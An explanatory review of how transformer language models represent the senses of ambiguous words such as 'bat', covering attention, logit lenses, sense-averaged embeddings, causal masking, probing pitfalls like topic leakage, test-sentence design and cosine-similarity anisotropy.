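# How language models represent the senses of ambiguous words

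## What it means for a model to assign a sense to a word

A language model is a program that predicts text by computing a probability for everything that could come next after a given stretch of words. Many words are ambiguous. "Bat", for example, can mean a flying mammal or the club a player uses to hit a ball, and a model has to treat the two differently to continue a text sensibly. The sentences "In the dark cave she saw a bat" and "At the baseball game she saw a bat" end in the same four words, but a good model should give a higher probability to a mention of wings after the first and a batter after the second. Since "bat" is spelled the same way in both, the model's processing of the word has to differ at some point before it predicts the continuation. A growing body of experiments examines where this difference arises and what form it takes.

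### Homonyms, polysemous words and the stored list

A sense is one of the conventional meanings of a word form, the spelling that those meanings share. A homonym is a word with unrelated senses. Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy*, a survey of the field, give the examples "bat", "match" and "mole". A polysemous word has related senses, as "mouse" does for the rodent and the computer device, or "school" for a building, its administration and its sports team. Polysemy is far more common than homonymy. Haber and Poesio cite an estimate that only about 4% of English words have unrelated meanings. Another estimate is that 40% of frequent English words are polysemous, and some linguists hold that practically every content word is.

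The boundary between homonymy and polysemy is blurred. Speakers disagree about whether two meanings are related, and they sometimes invent a history that connects them. Etymology does not settle the question, because it is unclear how far back to trace a word. Haber and Poesio therefore label pairs of senses rather than whole words. For "bat", the animal and the club are unrelated, but the club and a player's turn "at bat" are related. A finding about clear homonyms may not apply to words with related senses, such as "mouse" or "school".

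Linguists and psychologists also dispute how the mind stores senses. On the sense enumeration view, which goes back to Katz and Fodor in 1963, the mental lexicon lists each sense as a separate entry, as a dictionary does. Critics reply that the list would be enormous (a reviser of the *Oxford English Dictionary* compiled 645 meanings of "run") and that no one has a principled rule for when a new use needs a new entry. On the main rival view, a word has a single stored representation, from which context shapes each reading. Proposals for its contents range from a bare set of constraints to a rich record of what a thing is made of and what it is for. Haber and Poesio find that the evidence favours hybrids, in which a single entry has some internal structure of senses.

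What it means for a language model to assign a sense to a word depends on the disputed question of whether senses form a list or are shaped anew by context. A model that held a list would pick an entry from it. If context shapes the sense, the model would instead form a representation that is closer to some uses of the word than to others.

### How a transformer processes a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives each an integer identifier. Svozil (2026) points out in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* that identifier 7193 is no closer in meaning to 7194 than to 20. The model uses the identifier only to look up a vector, called the input embedding, in a learned table. This vector does not depend on context, so if "bat" is a single token, it has the same input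 embedding whether it refers to the animal or the piece of baseball equipment.

A stack of layers then changes the vector step by step. The vector that a model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) writes the passage from one layer to the next as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for whatever layer $\ell$ computes. Each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Researchers call the running sum at a token's position the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that all components share.

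The layers contain feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. Attention makes the hidden state at "bat" depend on "cave". An attention head multiplies each hidden state by learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at "bat" with the keys of the other tokens, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. If "cave" receives a large weight, the vector at "bat" gains a component that comes from "cave". A head can learn to pick out such cues, the parts of a context that show which sense is meant, because training sets its matrices.

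After the last layer, the output matrix $W_U$ converts the final hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Leaving aside the normalisation that models apply before the output matrix, each token's logit is a sum of contributions from the input embedding and every attention and feed-forward block, because matrix multiplication is linear. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes this decomposition.

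The same matrix gives researchers a direct way to read a hidden state from the middle of the stack. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, skips the remaining layers and treats layer $\ell$ as if it were the last:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U^{\top}\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens gives a list of likely next tokens at each layer for "bat" in the cave sentence, so one can look for the layer at which words about flying rise to the top. These lists predict the next word, however, and are only indirect evidence of the sense of "bat". The lens can also miss a difference between two senses if it lies along directions to which the output matrix barely responds. Later lenses are designed to correct for the fact that a middle layer may store information in a different form from the last layer. The tuned lens learns an adjustment for each layer, while the J-lens uses web text to estimate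 how a small change at a given layer alters the top layer on average (*MicroLens*, 2026). According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the tuned lens gives better-calibrated predictions at intermediate layers than the logit lens.

### One vector for several senses

Before any context has had an effect, the model has only the input embedding of "bat". What such a vector can contain is a question older than transformers. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which learn a single vector for each word from the words that occur near it. (They use "polysemous" for any ambiguous word, homonyms included.)

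Their argument starts from a thought experiment. Suppose that someone went through the whole corpus and replaced every "bat" with one of two labels, according to its sense, and then trained a separate vector for each label. Under a simplified model of how text arises, the original vector of a word $w$ with senses $s_1$ and $s_2$ approaches, as the corpus grows,

$$v_w \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_1} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_2},$$

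where $f_1$ and $f_2$ count the occurrences of each sense. The reason is simple once one intermediate result is in place: up to a fixed linear transformation, a word's vector is the average of the contexts in which the word appears. The contexts of "bat" are a mixture of animal contexts and sports contexts, and the average of a mixture is the weighted average of its parts. If "bat" meant the animal in three occurrences out of four (an invented figure), its vector would be three parts animal and one part club, and so would lie much closer to the dominant sense, the one that the word has most often.

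Arora and colleagues tested the formula on artificial homonyms. They chose pairs of words at random, replaced both members of each pair with a single made-up word, retrained, and compared the new vector with the predicted average. For GloVe, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.91 with ten pairs and with a thousand. It fell to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, when made-up words had replaced about 90% of the vocabulary. So the average approximates the new vector well, but not exactly. Because the paired words were unrelated, the test is a better guide to words with unrelated senses, such as "bat", than to words with related senses, such as "mouse".

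Recovering the sense vectors from a word's vector requires further assumptions, because infinitely many pairs of vectors have the same average. Arora and colleagues required each word's vector to be built from at most five of about 2,000 directions shared by all words. The directions they recovered for "tie" separated clothing from sports results. Sparse autoencoders now apply a related idea to hidden states.

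It is less certain how much of this holds for a transformer. The theorem covers word2vec and its relatives, not input embeddings that a model learns together with dozens of layers. Svozil adds that the average cannot identify the sense of any single occurrence, and that a transformer's handling of context need not take the form of this sum. BERT, a transformer from Google, does offer a suggestive parallel, since its input embedding for "rock" lies somewhere between the geological and musical senses. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, found that the embedding's nearest neighbours include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff", but also "pop" and "punk".

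The philosopher Grindrod uses this to answer the dispute about stored lists, arguing that a transformer stores no list of senses. It has one vector per token, which serves as a core meaning, and attention modifies that vector in practically every context. The possible results form a continuous space. Grindrod concedes that the model therefore handles homonyms in the same way as polysemous words, so "bat" gets one core meaning even though the animal and the club have nothing in common. The argument assumes that transformers interpret text and that their hidden states contain the interpretation. It also allows for something close to a list in practice, because hidden states could vary continuously and still form separate clusters, one for each sense. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) reports evidence of such clusters in BERT.

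### Why a later cue cannot reach an earlier word

BERT is a bidirectional model: it learned by filling in masked words, and each token can draw on the text on both sides. GPT, Llama and Qwen are decoder models, which predict text from left to right, and in them a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for attention with this restriction built in:

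$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \text{ for } j>i.$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The matrix $M$ adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, so those tokens get a weight of exactly zero.

A decoder model has the same hidden state at "bat" in "The bat flew" and "The bat broke", at every layer. The input vectors for "The" and "bat" are the same in both sentences, as are their positions. Each layer's update at "bat" depends only on the states of those two words, because the third word has zero attention weight. If the states match at one layer, they therefore match at the next. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about any two texts that begin alike, describing the states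 of the shared opening as identical "by construction".

If two sentences are identical up to "bat" and then continue with "flew" or "broke", GPT-2's state at "bat" is the same in both, so anything computed from that state alone, such as a logit-lens reading or a classifier's output, must also be the same. Making the model larger or training it longer would not change this. The cue first makes a difference at "flew" or "broke", where attention can combine it with the earlier "bat", so experiments with late cues look for the sense there. In BERT, "flew" can alter the vector at "bat" in the first layer. If a study finds that BERT separates the senses at "bat" in such sentences and GPT-2 does not, the result only shows that BERT has access to the cue at that position and GPT-2 does not.

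The opening pair of sentences avoids the problem because "cave" and "baseball" come before "bat". Springer and colleagues avoided it by giving the model the whole text twice, so that the second "bat" follows the first "flew". In Mistral-7B, a decoder model, the states of a sentence's repeated opening contained information about how the sentence ended.

### Encoded, used and shown

A model can be said to assign the animal sense to "bat" in up to three ways. Its hidden state may encode the sense, so that an observer with access to the state could tell which sense is meant. The model may use that information, so that altering it would change the model's predictions. The sense may also show in what the model writes. A model can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

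A model can encode a word's sense without using it. Rogers and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that finding a pattern with a classifier does not show how the model uses it. In the cave sentence, a classifier might identify the sense from the hidden state at "bat" because attention has copied information from "cave" there, while the model bases its continuation on the token "cave" itself. Information can also be present without reaching the output. *What do your logits know?* notes that lens readings have contained facts that a model had been instructed not to reveal. Similarly, if a model continues either sentence with "It was old", its output does not show which sense it encoded. Conversely, a decoder model may write about an animal after "The bat flew" even though its hidden state at "bat" contains no information from "flew".

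Measurements of encoding and output have given different results. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared the same word in two contexts in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and became more alike in the late ones, but the next-token predictions differed most at the end. Measuring only late-layer similarity would therefore have underestimated how strongly the models distinguished the two uses. However, the study kept only sentence pairs for which a model's predictions already differed by a set amount, so its results don't show how often a model fails to distinguish the senses.

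A model has committed to a sense once its predictions follow that sense and no longer the other. After the cave sentence, a committed model gives substantial probability to continuations that fit only the animal and almost none to those that fit only the club, and it keeps doing so over the following words. If a model encodes one sense but its predictions still allow both, it has not yet committed. The sense does not have to be encoded at the ambiguous word, since the predictions may depend on the hidden state at "flew". Commitment is a matter of degree, and it can change as the text continues. For example, "The bat flew" points to the animal until "out of his hands" follows.

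Other researchers use "commitment" to describe a change across layers. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to find the layer at which the eventual answer rises most sharply in the ranking. In a Qwen model, this was layer 25 on all four question sets, and accuracy on one set jumped at that layer from 0.26, about chance, to 0.87. In a Llama model, it was layer 18 on three sets and layer 23 on the fourth. Their measure locates the layer at which a single prediction settles, whereas commitment to a sense depends on whether the predictions at successive tokens keep to the same reading of "bat".

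## How test sentences are built and what can go wrong

Every experiment on how a model represents the senses of "bat" uses sentences in which the word's sense is already known, and the choice of sentences limits what the results can show. If every animal sentence mentions a cave and every sports sentence mentions a stadium, the hidden states at "bat" may differ only because of those context words. Researchers mostly take their sentences from a few existing resources, each made for its own purpose.

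### The main resources

SemCor, from 1993, is a collection of English documents labeled with senses from WordNet, a database of English word senses. It has over 226,000 labels in 352 documents, according to *SenWiCh* (Goworek, Karlcut and colleagues, 2025). Researchers mainly use it to train systems for word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing a word's sense in context from a fixed list. Nobody wrote SemCor's sentences to match one another, so it controls very little. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2020) adds that it lacks many senses that occur in the standard tests and has few examples of others. WordNet's distinctions are also very fine. Two of its eight senses of the noun "star" differ only in whether the celestial body is visible from Earth at night.

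Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) built the Word-in-Context dataset (WiC), which replaces the list of senses with a yes-or-no question about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Goworek and colleagues show the format with "A bat flew out of the cave as the sun set" and "He swung the bat with all his strength". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados wanted a test on which a model with one fixed vector per word could only guess. WiC has 5,428 training pairs, 638 development pairs and 1,400 test pairs, half of them with matching senses. The sentences are usage examples from WordNet and two other dictionaries, and a pair counts as a match if both examples illustrate the same dictionary sense. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose senses lay close together in WordNet. People without access to the sense lists judged 80% of a sample of test pairs correctly, but only 57% of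 a sample of the removed pairs.

Even after this pruning, WiC has no stated threshold for how much two uses of a word must differ to count as different meanings. "Bat" has the same meaning in "He swung the bat" and "He was first at bat" if senses are divided coarsely, but not if they are divided finely. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, gave six open models new questions in the WiC format, with and without a list of candidate senses. When the models reasoned before answering, the list raised their mean accuracy from 78.5% to 84.9% on coarse distinctions and from 66.8% to 71.4% on fine ones. Zhou and colleagues concede that the list also gives the model information about the word, so the gain does not come only from knowing how finely to divide senses. But when people re-examined 140 of the models' errors on the fine distinctions, they agreed with the model's answer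 in 76 cases. A score on such pairs therefore partly measures agreement with how a dictionary divides senses.

Loureiro and colleagues built CoarseWSD-20 to test how well BERT could distinguish senses when the distinctions were clear and training examples were plentiful. It covers 20 nouns with 53 senses in 33,566 sentences from Wikipedia. The labels come from Wikipedia's links. If an editor linked "crane" to the article on the bird, the sentence is an example of the bird sense. "Crane", which can be a bird or a machine, is a close parallel to "bat", which is not in the dataset. In a check on 1,000 sentences, people chose the right sense at least 96% of the time for every noun except "club" (86%) and "bass" (90%). All the target words are nouns with clearly distinct senses, but the surrounding text varies freely.

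In *RAW-C*, Trott and Bergen (2021) also controlled the surrounding text. They adapted short sentences from psychological experiments. Their example is "bat", with the sentences "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". Each of the 112 words has four such sentences, two per sense, which gives 672 pairs. Usually only one word differs between the sentences, and the ambiguous word always keeps the same part of speech and inflection. To test whether distances in a model follow human intuitions, which come in degrees, they had 77 students rate how related the two uses in a pair were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The median rating was 4 for uses of the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word and 0 for different senses of a homonym.

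The British eDom norms, which Maciejewski and Klepousniotou published in 2016, record how frequent 100 British speakers judged the two meanings of each of 100 homonyms to be. Researchers can use them to choose words and identify the dominant sense, but the norms contain no sentences. For *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), Ma, Xie and colleagues took their English homonyms from this list and had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each sense, keeping the word in its base form, without endings or capitals. This produces equal numbers of sentences for both senses with little effort. Three linguists checked the sentences for grammar and meaning, but Ma and colleagues warn that they may still sound unnatural, especially for infrequent homonyms.

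Models can also sort sentences that people have written. For Kannada, a language of southern India, Goworek and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label sentences from a corpus. Native speakers then picked 30 to 40 per sense, and another person verified them. Labelling by a model saves reading when a sense is rare. If a sense accounts for 4% of a word's uses, an annotator has to read 25 sentences on average to find one example, and in one Kannada case automatic selection cut this to about three. However, sentences that one model sorts easily may also be easier than average for the models being tested.

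### Faults that imitate a difference in sense

In the WiC-style pair above, the first "bat" comes before "flew" and "cave", so a decoder model's state at "bat" contains no cue to its meaning. In the other sentence, "swung" comes before "bat", so comparing the two states would compare one without a cue to one with a cue. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of the Pythia decoder models, uses only the 504 noun pairs in RAW-C, because the cue for a verb comes after it, as in "broke the promise". The problem varies with the language. *Bidirectional Transformer Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words in Context* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024) introduces a Spanish counterpart of RAW-C with 102 nouns and 812 pairs. In examples such as "aceite de oliva" (olive oil) and "aceite de motor" (motor oil), the cue follows the noun. The bidirectional models tested in that paper can use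 this cue when representing the noun, but decoder models can't.

The position of the ambiguous word can distort results even when a cue comes before it. In "The old bat slept", "bat" is the third word, while in "After the last match of the season he sold his bat" it is the eleventh. A transformer's hidden states depend on both position and the words, and a decoder model has more text to draw on late in a sentence. If the animal sentences in a set tend to mention "bat" early and the sports sentences late, a classifier could tell them apart by position. Rivière and colleagues avoided natural sentences because their length and the position of the target word vary too much to isolate the effect of meaning.

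In *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) point out that some tokenizers encode the same word differently depending on its position. "Bat" at the start of a sentence may be a different token, or series of tokens, from "bat" after "the", so the model would start from different input embeddings. The same problem arises if the test sentences use the plural "bats" for the animal but the singular "bat" for the sports equipment. When a tokenizer splits a word, researchers must also decide which pieces to read. In about 22% of the WiC test pairs, at least one target word was missing from BERT's vocabulary, and Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados averaged the vectors of its pieces.

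"She saw a bat" and "She will bat next" differ in both meaning and grammar. A model has to distinguish nouns from verbs even if it doesn't distinguish the animal from the sport. Ma and colleagues found that, in nearly every comparison, models separated a homonym's senses more strongly when the senses differed in part of speech than when they shared one. (In their conclusion they state the reverse, which contradicts their results.) A test set that mixes the noun and the verb "bat" would therefore overstate how well a model separates the senses.

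Unequal frequencies can make a useless classifier look good. If 90 of 100 "bat" sentences concern the animal, a classifier that always answers "animal" scores 90%. The most extreme case in CoarseWSD-20 is "pitcher", with 6,403 training sentences about the baseball player and 18 about the container. Always answering "player" gives 99.5% accuracy on the test sentences. Loureiro and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each sense's score, and the same strategy scores 49.9 on that measure. Using the same number of test sentences for each sense also prevents a classifier from scoring well this way, but the language model itself may still favour the sense that was more common in its training text. Trott and Bergen also collected ratings of each sense's dominance, which can be used to check whether errors fall on the rarer sense. These ratings are speakers' estimates,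 though, and may not match the frequencies in a model's training text.

Labels can also be too broad. The label "sport" would put the club, a player's turn "at bat" and perhaps a winged team mascot into one class. Loureiro and colleagues find this fault in an earlier dataset, WIKI-PSE, which sorts everything in Wikipedia into eight general classes. It labels "bank" mainly as a location, which merges the financial institution with the side of a river. A classifier could score perfectly on such labels without distinguishing the two senses.

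Finally, the same cue words may appear in training and in testing. A classifier trained on "In the cave he saw the bat" can label "She left the cave when she heard the bat" just by associating "cave" with the animal. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes a related weakness in experiments that label every word of a text, where the classifier may identify the word and output its memorized label. The training and test sets inevitably share many words because hidden states are computed from whole sentences. In a "bat" experiment, the labelled word is always the same, so the classifier can't use its identity to tell the senses apart, but it can use the neighbouring words.

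### When the classifier detects the topic

Even a set with only the last of these faults leaves an experiment open to topic leakage, in which information about the subject of the text is mistaken for information about the word's sense. A classifier trained on the states at "bat" learns whatever separates the animal sentences from the sports sentences. That might be a component that represents the animal sense, or a trace of a cue such as "cave", which attention could equally copy to any later noun. Either would predict every label correctly, so a high score doesn't show which one the classifier learned.

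In CoarseWSD-20, the surrounding words are usually enough to identify an ambiguous word's sense. Loureiro and colleagues trained a FastText classifier, which averages fixed vectors for the words of a sentence and ignores their order. It computes no hidden state for the ambiguous word, yet it identified the correct sense in 93.8% of cases on average. They compared it with a nearest-neighbour method that averages BERT's vectors for each sense in the training sentences and assigns a new occurrence to the sense with the closest average. This method reached 94.0% with BERT-base and 95.8% with BERT-large. On "crane", FastText scored 94.9% and BERT-base 93.6%. Accuracy in the mid-nineties on such sentences is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state at the ambiguous word encodes its sense.

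The results change when rarer senses count as much as common ones, as they do in macro-F1. FastText falls to 84.9, while the nearest-neighbour method scores 94.5 with BERT-base and 96.4 with BERT-large. Part of this gap could come from the nearest-neighbour method itself, which compares averages and so ignores how often each sense occurred in training. But the BERT models that Loureiro and colleagues trained further on the task do pick up those frequencies, and they still scored about 95. So BERT seems to provide information that a plain average of the words does not, though that information could still be a better summary of the topic.

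Sentence topic is a weaker clue in WiC, but it still helps. A bag-of-words comparison, which averages the words of each sentence and measures how similar the two averages are, reached 58.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large reached 65.5%. A method that treats the target word like any other therefore achieved more than half of BERT's lead over guessing.

However, a word can keep the same sense across different topics. *KSU KDD* (2013) describes an early attempt to find senses by grouping texts by topic. The method split 13 occurrences of "promotion" in the sense of encouragement across four groups, because some concerned business, others conflict and others sums of money. Similarly, "bat" in the animal sense would appear in texts about caves, viruses and vampires. A classifier that had learned to detect caves might recognize this sense in nature writing but miss it in a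 medical report.

Topic can be good evidence of a word's sense, and people rely on it too. If a model infers from "cave" that "bat" means the animal, it has assigned a sense. But the hidden state can contain the clue "cave" whether or not the model has made that inference, and the classifier's score is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs sentences for which the two explanations predict different results.

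### Separating topic from sense

The sentence "In the cave the batter dropped his bat" uses "bat" to mean the club, but the setting suggests the animal. A classifier that relies on the word "cave" should answer "animal", while one that detects the sense of "bat" should answer "club". If a classifier trained on ordinary sentences gets many such cases right, it cannot be relying on words like "cave". But "batter" is typical of sports texts, so the classifier may have given it more weight than "cave". Errors are also hard to interpret, because the language model itself may have represented the wrong sense.

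Testing a classifier on cue words left out of its training data helps show whether it has memorised the cues it was trained on. For "bat", the training sentences might contain "cave" and "dugout", while the test sentences contain only "belfry" and "bullpen". *Dive into the Chasm* (2024) applies the idea to whole topics, comparing classifiers' performance on topics from their training data with their performance on new ones. But new cue words may be too similar to the old ones. A model's vectors for "cave" and "grotto" are probably similar, so a classifier that responds to one will respond to the other. Leaving out a whole kind of cue is a harder test, for example training on places and testing on adjectives such as "furry" and "wooden".

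Random labels are another way to check for memorisation. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gives every word form a random part of speech and trains the classifier again. If the classifier fits these labels as well as the real ones, it's relying on the identity of the words. For "bat", a researcher could split the cue words into two arbitrary groups, with "cave" and "bullpen" in one and "belfry" and "dugout" in the other. If a classifier learns this split as easily as the real one, it doesn't need information about sense to learn the real one.

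A bag-of-words baseline shows how high a method could score using only the words in a sentence, without their order. It is easy to compute, and every result from hidden states should include one. Hidden states need to beat the baseline to provide evidence that the model represents word senses, but a higher score isn't proof, since they can also contain information about word order or more accurate information about the topic.

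The most direct check is to run the classifier on another word in the same sentence. In "In the cave he saw the bat", a decoder model has not yet reached "bat" when it processes the second "the". If the classifier distinguishes cave sentences from dugout sentences as accurately at that "the" as at "bat", its success at "bat" can be explained without any representation of the word's sense. In BERT, "the" can draw on "bat", so the comparison needs a parallel sentence with an unambiguous noun, such as "In the cave he saw the coat". Ma and colleagues apply a similar correction to distances. They measure the similarity of randomly chosen words, both within the sentences for one sense and between the sentences for the two senses, and subtract these values from the corresponding similarities for the homonym. This removes the part of the difference that any word in those sentences would show.

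### Building a small "bat" set

To test whether a decoder model encodes the sense of "bat", a researcher needs at least two sentences, such as "In the cave he saw the bat" and "In the dugout he saw the bat" (a dugout is the shelter where a baseball team waits). In both, the cue comes before "bat", so the model can use it, and "bat" is a singular noun and the seventh and last word. If the tokenizer splits "dugout" into two tokens, "bat" moves one position later in that sentence. Otherwise, any difference between the model's states at "bat" must come from "cave" and "dugout" rather than from position, inflection or part of speech.

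A difference between the model's states for "bat" might arise with any two places, even if both suggested the same sense. The researcher adds "In the belfry he saw the bat" and "In the bullpen he saw the bat" (a bullpen is where pitchers warm up), so that each sense has two sentences, as in RAW-C. If the state for "cave" is closer to the one for "belfry" than to the one for "dugout", and the state for "bullpen" is closest to the one for "dugout", a change of place alone no longer explains the result. The new places can also serve as held-out cue words.

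The states could still reflect the type of place. To test this, the researcher replaces "bat" with "coat" in all four sentences. "Coat" means the same thing in a cave and a dugout, so a difference at "coat" shows how much the place alone contributes. If the classifier trained on "bat" also labels the coat in the cave as "animal", it is detecting the place. Only a clearly larger difference at "bat" suggests something specific to that word.

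The next four sentences combine each place with each verb: "In the cave he fed the bat", "In the cave he swung the bat", "In the dugout he fed the bat" and "In the dugout he swung the bat". Each place now occurs once with each sense of "bat". A classifier that has learned from the earlier sentences to detect places will get exactly two of these four right, the same as guessing, while one that detects the sense can get all four. Work on neurons and features uses a related design, which crosses the word with its meaning.

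The verbs are now the cue, so a bag-of-words method could find the answer from "fed" or "swung" alone. "She sanded the doll and fed the bat" and "She fed the doll and sanded the bat" prevent this. Both sentences contain the same words and end in "bat", so a bag-of-words method has to give the same answer for both and will be right only once. A third sentence, "She sanded the bat and fed the doll", checks for a classifier that responds to the nearest verb. If the classifier answers "animal" at "doll", it has detected "fed" and not the sense of "bat".

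The last added sentence, "In the morning he saw the bat", has no cue to the meaning of "bat", so it shows which sense the classifier reports by default. If that sense is "animal", correct "animal" answers on other sentences are weaker evidence that the classifier is using the cues, and the sentences about clubs are a better test.

People should judge all the sentences without seeing the intended labels, since an animal can fly into a dugout and someone can leave a club in a cave. The set now has sixteen sentences about one word in a few frames. This is enough to expose a bad explanation, but supporting a general claim would require other frames and other homonyms.

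### A toolkit for measuring contextual individuation

Handmade sets of test sentences are small and artificial. In September 2026, Marques and colleagues presented a toolkit that instead collects natural sentences automatically. It measures contextual individuation, which is how far a model distinguishes a word's occurrences by context. Their manual explains which error each design choice is meant to prevent, but reports no results for any model.

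The toolkit works with "bridge forms", words that appear unchanged in several subject areas with a different sense in each, such as "current" in electricity, finance and physical geography. The user assigns each sense a Wikipedia category before extracting anything, so that nobody can choose categories to get the cleanest result. The categories have to be narrow. "Geography" would mix economic with physical geography, and "Sport" would be too broad for the club sense of "bat". The program then gathers the introductions of articles in each category and its direct subcategories. It uses only the introductions, and only the first occurrence of the word in each, so that long articles don't dominate.

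The program finds the word among the tokens by comparing character positions in the original text, which avoids errors when a tokenizer encodes the same word in different ways. It discards occurrences beyond the length limit because it might otherwise read the wrong token. One pass through the model then produces the word's vector at every layer. If the tokenizer has split the word, the program uses the vector for the piece that contains the first letter, which in a decoder model is computed without the later pieces.

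The measure is the silhouette coefficient. For an occurrence $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other occurrences in its own subject area and $b(i)$ its average distance to those in the other area. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),\,b(i))}.$$

If an occurrence of "bat" from zoology lies at an average distance of 0.2 from the other zoology occurrences and 0.5 from those in sport (invented figures), its score is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5, or 0.6. A score near zero means the two areas overlap. The toolkit averages the scores for each layer. It uses cosine distance because a vector's length also depends on word frequency and position.

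The program always compares two areas at a time. With three, the usual formula takes $b(i)$ from the nearest other area, which can mislead. If the areas for "bat" were zoology, cricket and baseball, the two sports would lower each other's scores, and zoology would look unusually distinct only because it had no close neighbour. The program computes the scores from the full vectors and uses two-dimensional plots only as illustrations, because reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can create or hide a separation. When it plots the input embeddings next to the last layer, it uses the same axes for both, so that a shift between the plots cannot come from a change of axes.

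The input embeddings can also be used to check whether the occurrences share a token. These embeddings do not depend on context, so if the score there is not close to zero, the tokens differ. This could happen with "Bat" and "bat", because the search ignores capitals but some tokenizers do not.

Marques and colleagues list several limits. The toolkit doesn't test for statistical significance or set a minimum number of occurrences. Wikipedia's categories change, so users need to archive the text they collect. Comparing BERT with GPT-2 is risky because GPT-2, a decoder model, has little context for a word near the start of a text. Taking the first occurrence in each introduction probably makes the chosen word more likely to appear there.

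Topic leakage is the most serious problem when drawing conclusions about sense. Marques and colleagues argue correctly that because the word form is constant, any separation in later layers must come from context. But context includes topic, and the toolkit uses the subject area as its label for the sense. If "bat" separates zoology from sport, the model may have distinguished the animal from the club, or it may only have distinguished zoological from sporting text. Running the same comparison on a word with one sense in both areas, such as "weight", would help to show which. If "weight" separates as clearly as "bat" does, the score for "bat" is not evidence that the model distinguishes its senses.

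## Distances between occurrences of the same word

A researcher can compare how a model represents "bat" in two sentences by measuring the distance between its hidden states at that word. The measurement requires no training and can be made at any layer. But the distance is a single number that combines any difference in the sense of "bat" with every other difference between the two states. Most of the difficulty is in finding a baseline to compare the distance with.

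### Cosine similarity in a narrow cone

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

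Hidden states crowd into a narrow cone, a condition researchers call anisotropy, so even the states of unrelated words have high cosines. If the states pointed evenly in all directions, those cosines would average about 0. One large component shared by all states is enough to produce high cosines. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, and (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1. Adding a third coordinate of 3 to every vector raises these cosines to 0.9 and 0.8, even though the differences between the vectors stay the same.

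Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model built from recurrent networks. In GPT-2, the average cosine between randomly chosen words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0, a cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of "bat" means that context has barely affected the word, but if they average 0.99, the same cosine means that the two occurrences are less alike than two arbitrary words. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average for random words at the same layer.

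### Context-specific states and sense clusters

Ethayarajh asked whether these models give each word one of a fixed number of sense vectors or a new vector in every context. He took words that occurred in at least five different contexts, averaged the cosines between each word's states and subtracted the baseline. This adjusted similarity fell with depth in all three models, so the deeper states were more specific to their context. The effect was strongest in GPT-2, where a word's states in the last layer were almost as different from one another as those of random words.

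However, a state can be specific to its context without being specific to a sense. The words whose states varied most included "the", "of" and "to", which do not have several distinct senses as "bat" does. Ethayarajh concluded that the variation comes from the variety of a word's contexts rather than the number of its senses. He also suggested that upper layers become context-specific in order to predict the next word. So if the states for "bat" in a cave sentence and a baseball sentence move apart from layer to layer, this alone is weak evidence that the model separates the two senses, because the states for "bat" in two cave sentences may move apart just as fast.

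In a further test, a single direction explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's states, after correcting for anisotropy. Ethayarajh took this, together with the behaviour of words like "the", as evidence against a fixed set of sense vectors. The results rule out the strictest version of such a set, in which every animal "bat" would have the same vector, but they are consistent with a looser version, in which the animal states scatter widely around one centre and the club states around another.

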